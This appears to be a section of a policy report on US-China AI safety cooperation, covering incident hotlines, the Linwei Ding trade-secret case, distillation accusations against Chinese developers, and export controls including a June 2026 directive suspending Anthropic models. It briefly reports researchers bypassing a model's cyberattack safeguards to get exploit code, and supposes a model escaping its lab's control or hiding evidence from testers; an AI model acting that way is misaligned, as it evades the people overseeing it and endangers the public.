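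The United States and China have used the Annex 13 rules together. After a China Eastern Airlines Boeing 737 crashed in southern China in March 2022, killing 132 people, American investigators travelled to China and helped to recover the cockpit recording in a Washington laboratory. Two years later, the Chinese authorities had still not published a cause. Under Annex 13, American experts took part in a Chinese investigation, which is more than any AI agreement has achieved, but the rules could not force Beijing to publish the findings.

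The rules would be even harder to apply to AI incidents. A plane crash leaves wreckage in one place, and both countries want to know if a type of aircraft they fly is unsafe. A model on a computer in Virginia could attack a bank in Shanghai through servers in Frankfurt, and the United States, China and Germany could each claim that the incident happened on its territory. Most of the evidence would be on the AI company's computers, and the company could refuse to show it to a foreign investigator.

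AI companies have their own reporting system. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023 to work on safety, and in March 2025 the Forum announced that all its members had signed an agreement to share information. The agreement covers flaws that attackers could exploit, threats such as attempts to break into a model, and model abilities that could endanger the public. It counts against the strongest version of the realist objection, because these companies compete fiercely and each has a reason to fear helping the others more than itself.

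But the Forum's founding members are all American. If one of them misused a rival's warning, the others could sue for breach of contract, and the same competition law governs what they may all discuss. They lose customers and staff to one another, but they don't fear that a competitor will turn a stolen secret into a weapon. An American company would have little hope of winning a similar contract case against a Chinese company if Beijing considered the matter one of national security. A joint agency could easily adopt the Forum's list of what to share, but not its means of enforcement.

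### Silence when it matters

Earlier hotlines between Washington and Beijing have worked poorly. Lim and Kok recall that American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts in 1999 after American planes accidentally bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. In February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after an American jet shot down a Chinese balloon. Manoj Harjani, who studies AI governance in Singapore, thinks the two governments could easily set up the new channel but doubts that they will use it effectively.

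In both cases the Americans wanted to talk but the Chinese would not answer, perhaps because a call would have forced Chinese leaders to respond before they had agreed on a position. A written notice partly avoids this problem, because Chinese banks can learn from it that they should take a program offline while officials in Beijing are still deciding how strongly to object.

A government that doesn't report an incident at all is a harder problem. It may not want to admit a failure, or may hope to fix it before anyone notices, and it can't report what its own companies have hidden from it. It has the most reason to report an incident that the other country will discover anyway and might mistake for an attack, as with the escaped model. Washington would be very unlikely to report a theft of model weights, because the laboratory would probably suspect Chinese spies and a report would tell China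 what Washington knew. Near misses would mostly stay secret too, since nobody abroad can see them.

The channel will therefore probably carry only a minority of serious incidents. That is a weak reason to reject it, because the United States gives up very little by having a channel it seldom uses. But officials in Washington should not take a month without reports as evidence that Chinese laboratories have had no accidents, because that mistake would do more damage than the missing reports alone.

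### False and selective alerts

A false warning could also do harm. Either government might report an imaginary attack to make the other country's banks shut down their payment systems, or to see how quickly they reacted. The receiver can limit the damage by requiring more evidence for more disruptive protective steps. A bank could copy its logs and block a dozen addresses on the strength of an unconfirmed notice, because those steps disrupt almost nothing. Before it stopped all payments, it should look for the attack in its own records. Each notice should include at least one detail that the receiver can check this way, such as an address from which the attack came.

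Governments would be more tempted to report selectively than to lie. Each could report the other's failures and withhold its own. Washington already accuses Chinese companies of copying American models, an accusation Beijing calls groundless, and in November Bessent said that people were using "dangerous" Chinese models in cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne. If the United States made such accusations through the channel, Chinese officials might dismiss a real warning as another one. Under the arrangement Bessent described in November, each government would report only on its own models, so neither could use the channel to accuse the other.

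That limit leaves a gap. If criminals downloaded an open Chinese model and used it to attack a hospital in Shanghai from a server in Texas, American officials might know first, but it would be unclear from the November description whether they should report it. A better rule would let either side warn of any attack in progress and leave complaints about whose model was used to ordinary diplomatic channels.

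The most dangerous false notice would come from a government that had ordered an attack but reported that one of its laboratories had lost control of a model, and asked the victim not to retaliate. The victim would need strong evidence to believe this. It could ask the sender to shut the system down at an agreed minute and watch whether the attack stopped. A stop would not prove the report true, since a government that ordered an attack could also call it off, but refusing the request would make the sender look guilty.

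Regular practice would help with several of these problems. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, and for decades operators at each end tested it every hour, often by sending passages of literature. The United States and China could regularly test the incident channel by sending each other an invented incident, with a reply due within an hour. The tests would reveal no secrets about anyone's models, and they would show whether someone answers and whether that person knows which banks to call.

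## AI trade-secret prosecutions and what they changed

American officials who fear that Chinese staff would carry secrets out of a joint agency can point to Linwei Ding, a Chinese software engineer at Google who copied more than a thousand confidential files about the company's AI supercomputers while forming ties with two Chinese companies. A jury convicted him in January 2026 of stealing trade secrets and economic espionage, but the judge threw out the espionage convictions in August.

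### What Ding took from Google

Google hired Ding in 2019 to write software that helped its chips run AI work efficiently, so he had permission to read much of what he later took. According to the US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), starting in May 2022 he copied text from internal files into the notes program on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account. Google logged file transfers and used software meant to catch leaks, but it did not discover these uploads for about 19 months.

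Ding moved 1,255 documents in total, or about 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*. Prosecutors alleged that the documents contained 105 trade secrets, The Wire China reported. The indictment's seven categories of secrets cover the design of Google's own AI chips, the machines that hold them, a custom network card and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one computer. None covers model weights or safety research.

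Less than a month after the first upload, the head of Rongshu, a young Beijing technology company, wrote to Ding about a job as chief technology officer at about $14,800 a month. Ding later helped Rongshu raise money from investors. By May 2023 he had founded his own company in Shanghai, Zhisuan, which planned to build software for managing AI supercomputers. MiraclePlus, a Chinese programme for start-ups, invested in Zhisuan, and an affiliate took a 7% stake. According to a Zhisuan document for colleagues, they had experience with Google's platform and "just need to replicate and upgrade it".

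Google noticed nothing until Ding uploaded more files from China in December 2023. He told an investigator that he wanted a record of his own work, and signed a statement that he had deleted everything. A colleague had been scanning Ding's badge at the office door so that he would seem to be in California. At the end of the month, Google learned that Ding had presented Zhisuan to investors in Beijing, and it then searched his older activity. The FBI searched his home on 6 January 2024, the day before he was due to fly to Beijing on a one-way ticket.

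### Why the espionage convictions fell

The jury found Ding guilty on all 14 counts, seven of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage, after an 11-day trial. An FBI official quoted in the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* called it the first conviction on AI-related economic espionage charges.

Both charges covered the same files. To prove espionage, prosecutors also had to show that Ding intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government or a body it controls. According to Courthouse News, Judge Vince Chhabria had ruled before the trial that they did not have to show that Beijing had ordered or sponsored the theft.

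The difficulty was that the thefts prosecutors put to the jury ended in April 2023, while their best evidence about the Chinese government came from that autumn. In November Ding circulated a presentation that cited China's national AI policies. In December he applied to a government talent programme in Shanghai, saying his product would help China match international computing power, and a Zhisuan memo discussed selling to government agencies and universities. Chhabria told prosecutors at a hearing that he found it very hard to infer Ding's intent in April from his actions in September or October. They answered that Ding could have had the plan from the start, and that downloading the files to his own computer in December was part of the same crime. Chhabria doubted that they had presented the download to the jury as a theft.

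Judge Chhabria acquitted Ding of all seven espionage counts on 20 August but left the seven theft counts standing, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). He found no sign that Ding's colleagues in China worked for the government or that Ding meant to give it the secrets. By late 2023 Ding had only "developed an intent to make money off the Chinese government", according to the ruling as quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026). Chhabria also called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

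On 1 September, Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution. Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026) gives the fine as $2,500, while Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) gives it as $25,000. Anthony Levandowski, who had no link to China, received a longer sentence of 18 months in 2020 for taking self-driving car secrets from Google, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Uber Executive Sentenced To 18 Months In Jail*. The Justice Department is appealing the acquittal in Ding's case, according to ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026), and Ding is appealing his theft convictions, according to MLex's *Former Google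 engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

The acquittal matters less to a realist than to a court, because in Grieco's formula China's gain counts whether or not the thief meant to help the Chinese government. A private company in Shanghai with better supercomputers would add to that gain. But the size of the gain is doubtful, since the indictment describes Zhisuan's investor pitches and plans and doesn't describe a working product.

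### Other convictions

A few other cases linked to China have ended in convictions for taking chips, chip designs or closely related technology. The IBM case predates the current AI boom, but the stolen software, like some of Google's, helped many servers work together.

| Defendant | What went to China, or was meant to | How the defendant got it | Charge and outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu Jiaqiang | Source code for IBM's file system for groups of servers | Worked for IBM as a developer | Economic espionage and trade-secret theft: pleaded guilty in 2017, five years in prison |
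| Xiaolang Zhang | Circuit-board plans for Apple's self-driving car | Worked for Apple, and planned to join the Chinese carmaker XPeng | Trade-secret theft: pleaded guilty in 2022, 120 days in prison |
| United Microelectronics, a Taiwanese chipmaker | Memory-chip designs from the American company Micron | Hired engineers from Micron's Taiwanese subsidiary | Trade-secret theft: pleaded guilty in 2020, $60 million fine |
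| Alan Hao Hsu and his company, Hao Global | Nvidia AI chips, in a scheme worth at least $160 million | Bought the chips and disguised where they were going | Smuggling and unlawful export: pleaded guilty in 2025 |

The Micron case had a second defendant, Fujian Jinhua, a Chinese state-backed chipmaker that had been developing memory chips with United Microelectronics. A judge acquitted Fujian Jinhua in 2024. As in the Ding case, prosecutors found it easier to show that secrets had left an American company than to prove the Chinese side's guilt.

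None of these cases came from safety cooperation. Xu, Zhang and Ding took secrets from their employers, United Microelectronics obtained them by hiring, and Hsu was a smuggler. None of the convictions involved breaking into an AI company's network from outside, although hackers are harder to identify and arrest than employees. The lack of cases from safety cooperation is only mildly reassuring about a joint agency, because the two governments have shared so little about AI safety that there has been almost nothing to steal that way.

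The thieves sought chip designs and supercomputer software, which are useless for checking whether a model hides evidence from its testers, so an agency would have no reason to hold them. Keeping the agency out of such work would greatly benefit the United States, with almost no loss to safety. China can also obtain such secrets through employees and smugglers, with or without an agency.

But Ding's method would work well inside an agency. He had permission to read the files, and he needed only a notes program to get them past Google's security. A specialist with access to a laboratory's training logs could do the same, or photograph the screen. That is another reason to keep the logs at the laboratory and give agency staff only short reports.

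Prosecution would also deter agency staff less than it deters Google employees. The FBI reached Ding one day before his flight, and the United States has no extradition treaty with China. A Chinese specialist who copied a file in Geneva and flew home would probably never stand trial. The agency could expel the specialist and the United States could stop sharing, but neither step would recover the file.

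### Accusations of distillation

American laboratories have also accused Chinese developers, in public statements and a memo to Congress, of copying their models through distillation, which requires only the models' answers. These accusations are not criminal findings, and the laboratories compete with the developers they accuse.

OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, had trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models. In February 2026 it told a congressional committee that people linked to DeepSeek had used outside services to disguise their access. It did not quantify the copying either time.

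Later the same month, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. According to Anthropic, the three sought abilities such as coding, using software tools and reasoning step by step. Anthropic said it had traced the accounts through internet addresses and other technical clues, but it did not publish the records, so outsiders could not check the count.

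The White House has since accused China of distillation on an industrial scale and promised to share intelligence with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, according to The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand*. Beijing's denial is general, but DeepSeek had answered OpenAI's claim in more detail in September 2025, in material published with a paper in *Nature*. DeepSeek said it had not deliberately trained on OpenAI's outputs, but that web pages in its training data contained many answers from OpenAI's models. This explanation is plausible because such answers are common online, but it does not address Anthropic's later claim about fraudulent accounts.

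If the accusations are true, they are more relevant to a joint agency than the Ding case is, because outside testers also need a model's answers. A limit on queries would easily prevent copying on the scale alleged against MiniMax, but not on the scale alleged against DeepSeek. The imagined bank test has 40 tasks, with ten attempts at each. If every attempt needed 100 exchanges with the model, the test would produce 40,000 exchanges, more than a quarter of DeepSeek's alleged total. A Chinese tester could collect that many hacking transcripts just by doing the agreed work. To prevent this, the laboratory would have to run such tests itself and release only the results, or let the tester see only a small sample of the transcripts.

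However, Anthropic warned that copied models may lack the safeguards of the originals, which would leave dangerous abilities in models that anyone can download. If so, the United States has more reason to help Chinese developers with safeguards, even while it tries to stop the copying.

### Tighter security and new sanctions

Companies had started to tighten their security before Ding's trial. The Financial Times reported that by mid-2024, Google and OpenAI were screening staff and recruits more closely because of concern about Chinese espionage. OpenAI later limited which employees could see sensitive projects and kept some systems off the internet. In September 2025, Anthropic stopped serving companies with majority Chinese ownership, wherever they operate. It is hard to attribute any of these steps to one case, because the companies were also worried about hackers and distillation.

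Government enforcement has also broadened. In February 2023, the Justice and Commerce departments set up a strike force against illegal exports of sensitive technology (Adams and Brown 2026, *United States v. Ding tests the limits of economic espionage*). Three years later, the United States imposed its first sanctions under a law against trade-secret theft. In *The Trump Administration Targets Trade Secret Theft Through First-of-Its-Kind Sanctions*, the law firm Steptoe advises companies to reassess how they bring in new employees and work with foreign partners, a review that would also cover a safety exchange with China.

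On 19 October 2026, the State Department used that law to sanction Zhisuan, MiraclePlus and three entities linked to MiraclePlus. Americans may no longer invest in them or buy significant amounts of their shares or bonds, according to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). The department had to find that a company had knowingly engaged in or benefited from a significant theft, but it did not have to prove intent to help Beijing. It could therefore impose the sanctions even though the espionage case had failed in court two months earlier.

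China's commerce ministry called the sanctions "egregious" and said the country's progress in AI had nothing to do with stolen secrets, ABC News reported. It promised unspecified countermeasures. The sanctions came less than a month after the two governments had agreed to set up the incident channel, and Trump and Xi still met in Shenzhen a month later. Disputes over theft evidently do not rule out safety talks, though they may make officials on both sides more reluctant to share important information.

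### The China Initiative

The Justice Department had already run a much wider campaign against Chinese economic espionage, the China Initiative, which began in November 2018. Many of its cases instead accused university scientists of hiding Chinese jobs or funding. MIT Technology Review counted 148 defendants in late 2021, nearly 90% of them of Chinese heritage. About a quarter had been convicted by then, though many cases were still open or involved people outside the United States.

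Several of the best-known cases against academics collapsed. Anming Hu, an engineer at the University of Tennessee, was charged with concealing a post at a Chinese university while he worked on research for NASA. His trial ended without a verdict, and a judge acquitted him on every charge in September 2021 (LexisNexis, *Prof. Anming Hu Acquitted*, 2021). Prosecutors dropped their case against Gang Chen, an engineer at MIT, in January 2022. In 2024, an appeals court overturned the last remaining conviction of Franklin Tao, a chemist in Kansas. The initiative also had successes, including the guilty plea in the Micron case.

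The Justice Department ended its China Initiative in February 2022, three months before Ding's first upload. Matthew Olsen, the official in charge, said he had found no sign that prosecutors acted out of racial bias, but that the programme had created a harmful impression that the department applied a lower standard for prosecuting people with ties to China. The suspicion of bias persisted in Ding's case, where his lawyers argued that prosecutors had improperly kept people of Chinese descent off his jury. The judge rejected the claim (Eslinger, 2026, *Ex-Google Worker Can't Get AI Secrets Retrial Over Jury Picks*).

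The sociologist Yu Xie and colleagues measured the fear in a survey of 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities between December 2021 and March 2022. About 72% did not feel safe as researchers, and 61% had thought about leaving the country. Of those who had won federal grants, 45% now avoided applying for them. These numbers are too high to dismiss, though an advocacy group, the Asian American Scholar Forum, helped run the survey, and frightened scientists may have been more likely to answer it. The survey also covered professors, not engineers at AI companies.

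A realist should count this as a drawback of secrecy. A scientist who leaves California for Beijing legally takes far more knowledge than an agency report would contain. The fear would also make it harder to staff an agency, which would need people who understand frontier models and can read Chinese. Many of those people are Chinese-born scientists in the United States, and they have seen prosecutors treat contact with Chinese colleagues as evidence of a crime. Before joining, they would want written permission listing what they could discuss and with whom. The list would also help prosecutors tell a deliberate leak from an authorised conversation.

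## Export controls, deemed exports and the Entity List

If an American engineer at a joint agency explained a controlled training method to a Chinese colleague in Washington, US law would treat the explanation as an export to China. The engineer could break the law by giving it without a licence. But the rules exempt published research. Much of the remaining safety information would need a licence only if the recipient worked for an organisation on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations subject to export licence requirements.

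### How a conversation becomes an export

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the main rules, the Export Administration Regulations, which cover goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. *Part 734* of the regulations defines their scope, and an agency's lawyer would work through it in roughly five steps.

The first legal question is whether the information counts as technology, because the export rules don't cover information outside that definition. By statute, technology includes information necessary to develop, produce or use a product, software or other technology, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). A laboratory's private training script would probably count. A notice that an AI system is attacking payment servers probably would not, because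 nobody could use the notice to build or run anything.

Next, the lawyer would look for an exclusion. Section 734.7 excludes published material, meaning anything the public can get and pass on without restriction. It also excludes a manuscript sent to a foreign co-author or reviewer with the intention of making it public. Section 734.8 excludes the results of fundamental research, which scientists ordinarily publish and for which they have accepted no commercial or national security restrictions. Research intended for publication qualifies even if no journal accepts it, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed Exports FAQs*.

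A company that decides to keep a result confidential loses the exclusion for fundamental research. This is a problem for an agency with graded access, because the secrecy that protects the American lead would also bring the material under export law. Review by the US government before publication is less of a problem, because research still counts as intended for publication if the company volunteers for the review and releases the research in line with it.

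A separate exclusion in Section 734.10 lets Americans share technology to develop a standard, including procedures for checking that products meet it, if they intend to publish the standard. With a few exceptions, the technology must either be off the government's control list or be on it only for anti-terrorism reasons.

If no exclusion applies, the third step is to ask whether anyone has released the technology. Under section 734.15, a person can release it by discussing it, writing it down for someone, or letting a foreigner inspect something that reveals it. BIS explained in 2016 that "merely seeing an item briefly" is not necessarily a release, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes. Code on a screen is therefore probably not released to a Chinese colleague who walks past it, but it is released to one who sits down and reads it.

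Releasing technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States is a deemed export, which the law treats as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. A scientist born in Shanghai who later became a Canadian citizen is therefore treated as Canadian. A Chinese citizen with an American green card is not treated as a foreign national, so many of the Chinese-born scientists an agency would want to hire could read such material freely.

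Moving the agency to Geneva would not avoid the rule. Sending a controlled file there would be an export to Switzerland, and showing it to a Chinese colleague there would be a deemed reexport to China. Section 734.20 lets foreign employers share some technology with staff of other nationalities. But one of its main provisions presumes that an employee with substantive contacts in China poses a risk of diversion, and a Chinese official on loan to the agency would have such contacts.

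Finally, the lawyer would check whether the export needs a licence. Technology that is covered by the regulations but not on the control list is labelled EAR99, and Americans can usually send it to China without a licence. They need one if the recipient is on the Entity List, if the technology is for a forbidden use such as weapons work, or if BIS has privately told the company that it needs one. Other departments have their own rules for nuclear and military technology. None of these exclusions would let anyone share classified test questions about pathogens.

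### A paper, a test method, a model and its weights

The table applies these steps to four things an American laboratory might share with a Chinese member of the agency's staff.

| Item | Does it count as technology under the rules? | Has the colleague received a release? | Is a licence needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety paper | No, because it is public | Does not matter | No, even for staff of a listed organisation |
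| Unpublished evaluation method | Probably, if someone needs it to develop or use a model | Yes, after reading or hearing it | Usually not, unless the colleague's employer is listed or the method contains controlled hacking technology |
| Query access to an unreleased model | Disputed | No, on BIS's long-standing view | Not normally, but BIS demanded one in June 2026 |
| Weights of an unreleased model | Probably | Yes, with a copy | Yes on paper for the most advanced models, under a rule that BIS does not enforce |

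Parts of an evaluation method may need to be classified separately. In the imagined bank test, the advice to give the model hacking tools and look for missing logs is probably EAR99. The working attacks are more likely to be controlled, because the control list covers some technology for developing software that breaks into computers. That control exempts information exchanged to repair a flaw or respond to a cyber incident, which would help with an urgent warning but not with a routine exchange of test results.

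Query access is the most contested of the four. BIS advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. The government could reply that distillation lets a rival copy a model's abilities from its answers alone. The Harvard essay points out a weakness in this reply. The deemed-export rule excludes the version of a program that a computer runs, even though engineers can laboriously reconstruct source code from it.

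The model's answers might still count as technology. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, suggests that an answer could be controlled if someone needs it to build or use a controlled item, such as a tool for cyberattacks. A Chinese tester might then be allowed to query the model but not to receive some of its answers. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members doubted existing law covered it.

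Weights fit the rules best, because anyone who has them can run the model. In January 2025 the Biden administration added the weights of the most advanced closed models to the control list, in a rule that also limited chip exports. The Bureau of Industry and Security left out open weights, which are already public. The rule took effect on 13 January, but companies had until 15 May to comply, according to the congressional watchdog GAO.

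Two days before that deadline, the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the rule. Its export control chief, Jeffrey Kessler, told officials not to enforce it, according to the law firm Akin's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*. The official regulations still contained part of the control in April 2026, though people often describe it as gone. Another law firm, Pillsbury, considers the rule still legally effective after a GAO ruling, and notes that the government has five years to bring a case. A laboratory that gave weights to an agency now would therefore be relying on the next administration not to enforce the rule either.

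Encryption partly avoids the problem. Under section 734.18, storing or sending unclassified technology is not an export if strong encryption protects it all the way to the intended recipient and nobody deliberately stores it in China or certain other countries. An agency could therefore hold an encrypted copy of a test or model in Geneva. It is less clear whether the exemption would cover a secure enclave, where the chip has to decrypt the material to run the test.

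### The June 2026 directive

Anthropic released two versions of one model on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a few Project Glasswing partners for defensive work. Researchers at Amazon then found a way to make Fable 5 identify software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

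Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June that immediately required it to have a licence to provide either model to anyone abroad or to any foreign national in the United States, including its own employees. The company could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) called the order a misunderstanding and objected that the letter gave no details of the security concern.

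Lutnick had used an "is informed" letter, which lets BIS privately tell one company that it needs a licence. BIS regularly sends such letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) called the breadth of this one unprecedented. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reported that officials feared military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models. An export control expert told Reuters that one of the powers Lutnick cited, which covers emerging technologies, had never been used by the department before.

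David Sacks, a former White House AI official, said the bypass made a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow. It later reported that every model it tested could produce the same demonstration attack, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. If so, cutting off Fable 5 did not keep anything in the Amazon report from Beijing. But Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, and its tests could not rule out a more serious bypass that nobody had found.

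Lawyers mostly criticized the order's scope. Lutnick had cited a rule about military intelligence in a defined set of countries, but the order applied equally to, for example, a Canadian accountant. He also treated remote access as an export, contrary to BIS's earlier advice. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, argued that rules designed for things that cross borders poorly suit models that stay on American servers. A customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June.

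Two Democrats and two Republicans in the House had already written to Lutnick to ask whether unrestricted models, including open ones, had the same abilities, and whether the department had consulted other agencies as the statute requires (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). According to S&P Global (2026), Kessler told Congress in July that there had been no interagency review and none was necessary. He added that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they did not cooperate voluntarily.

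The government lifted the licence requirement in two stages. On 26 June, Lutnick waived it on Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Fable 5 remained restricted. On 30 June he ended the requirement for both models, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

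Anthropic restored Mythos 5 only to a set of American organisations that the government had approved, and was still coordinating with officials over access for other partners, including foreign ones. An arrangement between the company and the government had replaced the licence rule. Anthropic also promised to report security risks and malicious use, and to work with officials on how it released future models. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the licence requirement, according to *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026).

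For a joint agency, the speed of the June order matters more than its weak legal basis. A Commerce Secretary could stop a testing exchange in an afternoon, without publishing a reason, and a company would be more likely to comply than to risk criminal penalties. Chinese officials would have to plan for that possibility. The order also locked out foreign researchers at Anthropic, and Rozenshtein warned that some of them may have been needed to fix the safeguards.

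### What an Entity List designation forbids

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Additions to the Entity List* (2025) put the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a non-profit research institute, on the list from 25 March 2025. BIS said the academy had acquired or tried to acquire American items to support China's military modernisation, and had developed large AI models and advanced chips for defence. The academy would otherwise be an obvious safety partner, since it helped host a meeting in Beijing in March 2024 at which Chinese and Western scientists discussed red lines for AI.

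On 16 January 2025, the US Commerce Department added Zhipu, a Beijing company that develops large language models, and nine related companies to the Entity List. The stated reason was that they advanced China's military modernisation through AI research (Federal Register, 2025). That description could fit almost any strong AI laboratory with government customers. Eight months before the listing, Zhipu had signed the safety commitments that leading AI companies made at a summit in Seoul.

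An exporter needs a licence to supply either organisation with anything subject to the regulations, including EAR99 technology that could go to most other Chinese bodies without one. Officials review applications with a presumption of denial. But a listing does not ban contact or change what counts as published.

| Contact with a researcher from a listed organisation | Licence needed? |
|---|---|
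| Sitting in the same meeting and discussing published work | No |
| Reading the organisation's papers or testing its open models | No |
| Exchanging drafts of a paper that both sides intend to publish | No |
| Writing a test procedure for a public standard, using EAR99 technology | No |
| Explaining an unpublished evaluation method that counts as technology | Yes |
| Supplying private testing software | Yes |

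Companies often avoid more than the law requires. After the United States listed the Chinese telecoms company Huawei in May 2019, some American engineers stopped taking full part in standards meetings because Huawei's engineers were in the room. In June 2020, BIS issued a rule that let them share certain technology with Huawei for standards work. That permission now covers listed organisations generally, so an agency would not have to wait 13 months for it.

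An agency should check the current list before inviting either organisation, because BIS can change an entry at any time. S&P Global reported in July 2026 that BIS had added nobody since October 2025, citing a think tank's finding that this was the longest gap since 2008. But existing entries do not lapse when additions stop. A committee of several departments can add an entry by majority vote but must vote unanimously to remove one.

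### China's own rules

On 16 October 2026, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some for models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne reported that the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but not access to them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. Beijing's draft is therefore looser on remote access than Lutnick's June letter. The draft also exempts technology already public through papers or open-source releases, and would simplify licensing for open-source exports. The commerce ministry said most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse.

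The newsletter ChinaTalk reported that exporters must register the listed technologies in advance until a final list takes effect. A Chinese laboratory could therefore face the same problem as an American one: it would be free to share its published work but might need permission to share an unpublished training method that made models safer.

Chinese data and secrecy laws are a bigger obstacle for incident reports and test results. Under the Data Security Law of 2021, companies need a government security assessment before they send "important data" abroad, and officials have wide discretion over what counts as important. The state secrets law, revised in 2024, also protects "work secrets", meaning information that is not a state secret but could do harm if leaked. The counter-espionage law covers documents and data related to national security but does not define them closely.

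A separate Chinese rule from 2021 forbids giving details of an undisclosed software flaw to foreign organisations other than the product's maker. If a Chinese laboratory's model found a flaw in an American payment program, the laboratory could tell the program's maker, but probably not the joint agency. A cautious Chinese engineer would say very little at a technical meeting without written approval, as would an American engineer who remembered the China Initiative.

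### Whether controls undercut safety talks

Some supporters of safety talks, such as Singer and McGuire, think export controls can continue alongside them if neither side uses safety to bargain over semiconductors. Events in 2026 mostly support this view, since neither the incident channel agreement nor the Shenzhen meeting depended on the United States relaxing its chip controls.

The opposing view is that controls damage the talks, as they arguably did in Geneva in 2024, and push away the people who would do the technical work. *Beijing AI academy slams inclusion on US Entity List* (Cheng, 2025) reports that the Beijing academy condemned its listing as unjustified and pointed out that it published its research and took part in safety dialogues. Other Chinese laboratories could conclude that talking to foreigners about safety does not protect them, though BIS listed the academy for military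 work, and taking part in safety dialogues does not rebut that charge.

Critics also doubt that controls preserve much of a lead. CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* argues that controls that are too strict encourage other countries to develop alternatives. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) argue that export controls cannot stop frontier AI from spreading. If they are right, Washington gives up the benefits of exchanging safety information to protect an advantage it will soon lose. The argument is stronger for models and methods than for chips, which are much harder to copy.

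Both views can be right, because they concern different meetings. Diplomats can agree on a hotline without discussing controlled technology, but engineers need to know who in the room works for a listed organisation before they compare unpublished tests. Export controls therefore determine which safety work the engineers can do together. An agency could mostly ignore export law if it confined itself to diplomacy, public standards and short warnings, but it would need permission to exchange some private research.

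### Licences and exemptions for joint work

An American laboratory could apply for a licence for each project. The departments of Commerce, State, Defense and Energy review such applications, so officials could remove anything dangerous. This would suit a planned year-long study but would be too slow for an incident. An application naming the Beijing academy or Zhipu would also face a presumption of denial.

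In his letter of 26 June, Lutnick used a faster method, exempting named organisations together with their foreign employees. The wording that Axios quotes makes no exception for Chinese citizens. He could do the same for an agency and a list of its staff, but he reserved the right to change the list "at any time", which would leave the agency dependent on one official's goodwill.

A standing exception in the regulations would be more reliable. BIS could write one that lets Americans give the agency information such as descriptions of dangerous behaviour, fixes for it and general testing methods without a licence. It should exclude weights, training code and working attacks. It would have to cover staff from listed organisations explicitly, because a listing overrides most existing exceptions. Congress could still block the exchange by law, as it largely has for NASA's work with China under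 the Wolf Amendment.

BIS could also narrow a listing instead of ending it. In the same notice that added Zhipu, it removed three Indian nuclear organisations to make joint research easier, but kept licence requirements for certain Indian reactors and fuel plants. A similar change could lift the restrictions on the Beijing academy's safety researchers and keep those on its chip work. But India is a partner of the United States, and it would be much harder to separate safety staff from other AI researchers in the same building than to separate a research centre from a reactor.

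The easiest step would be to ask BIS for written opinions before the agency opened. Companies can already request them under section 734.6. If BIS gave its opinion on a few sample files, such as a test summary and an incident notice, engineers would know what they could say without consulting a lawyer. China's commerce ministry and data regulators would need to give Chinese engineers similar guidance. Otherwise, an American exemption would only make it easier for information to flow from the United States to China.

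## Whether the exchange would be one-sided

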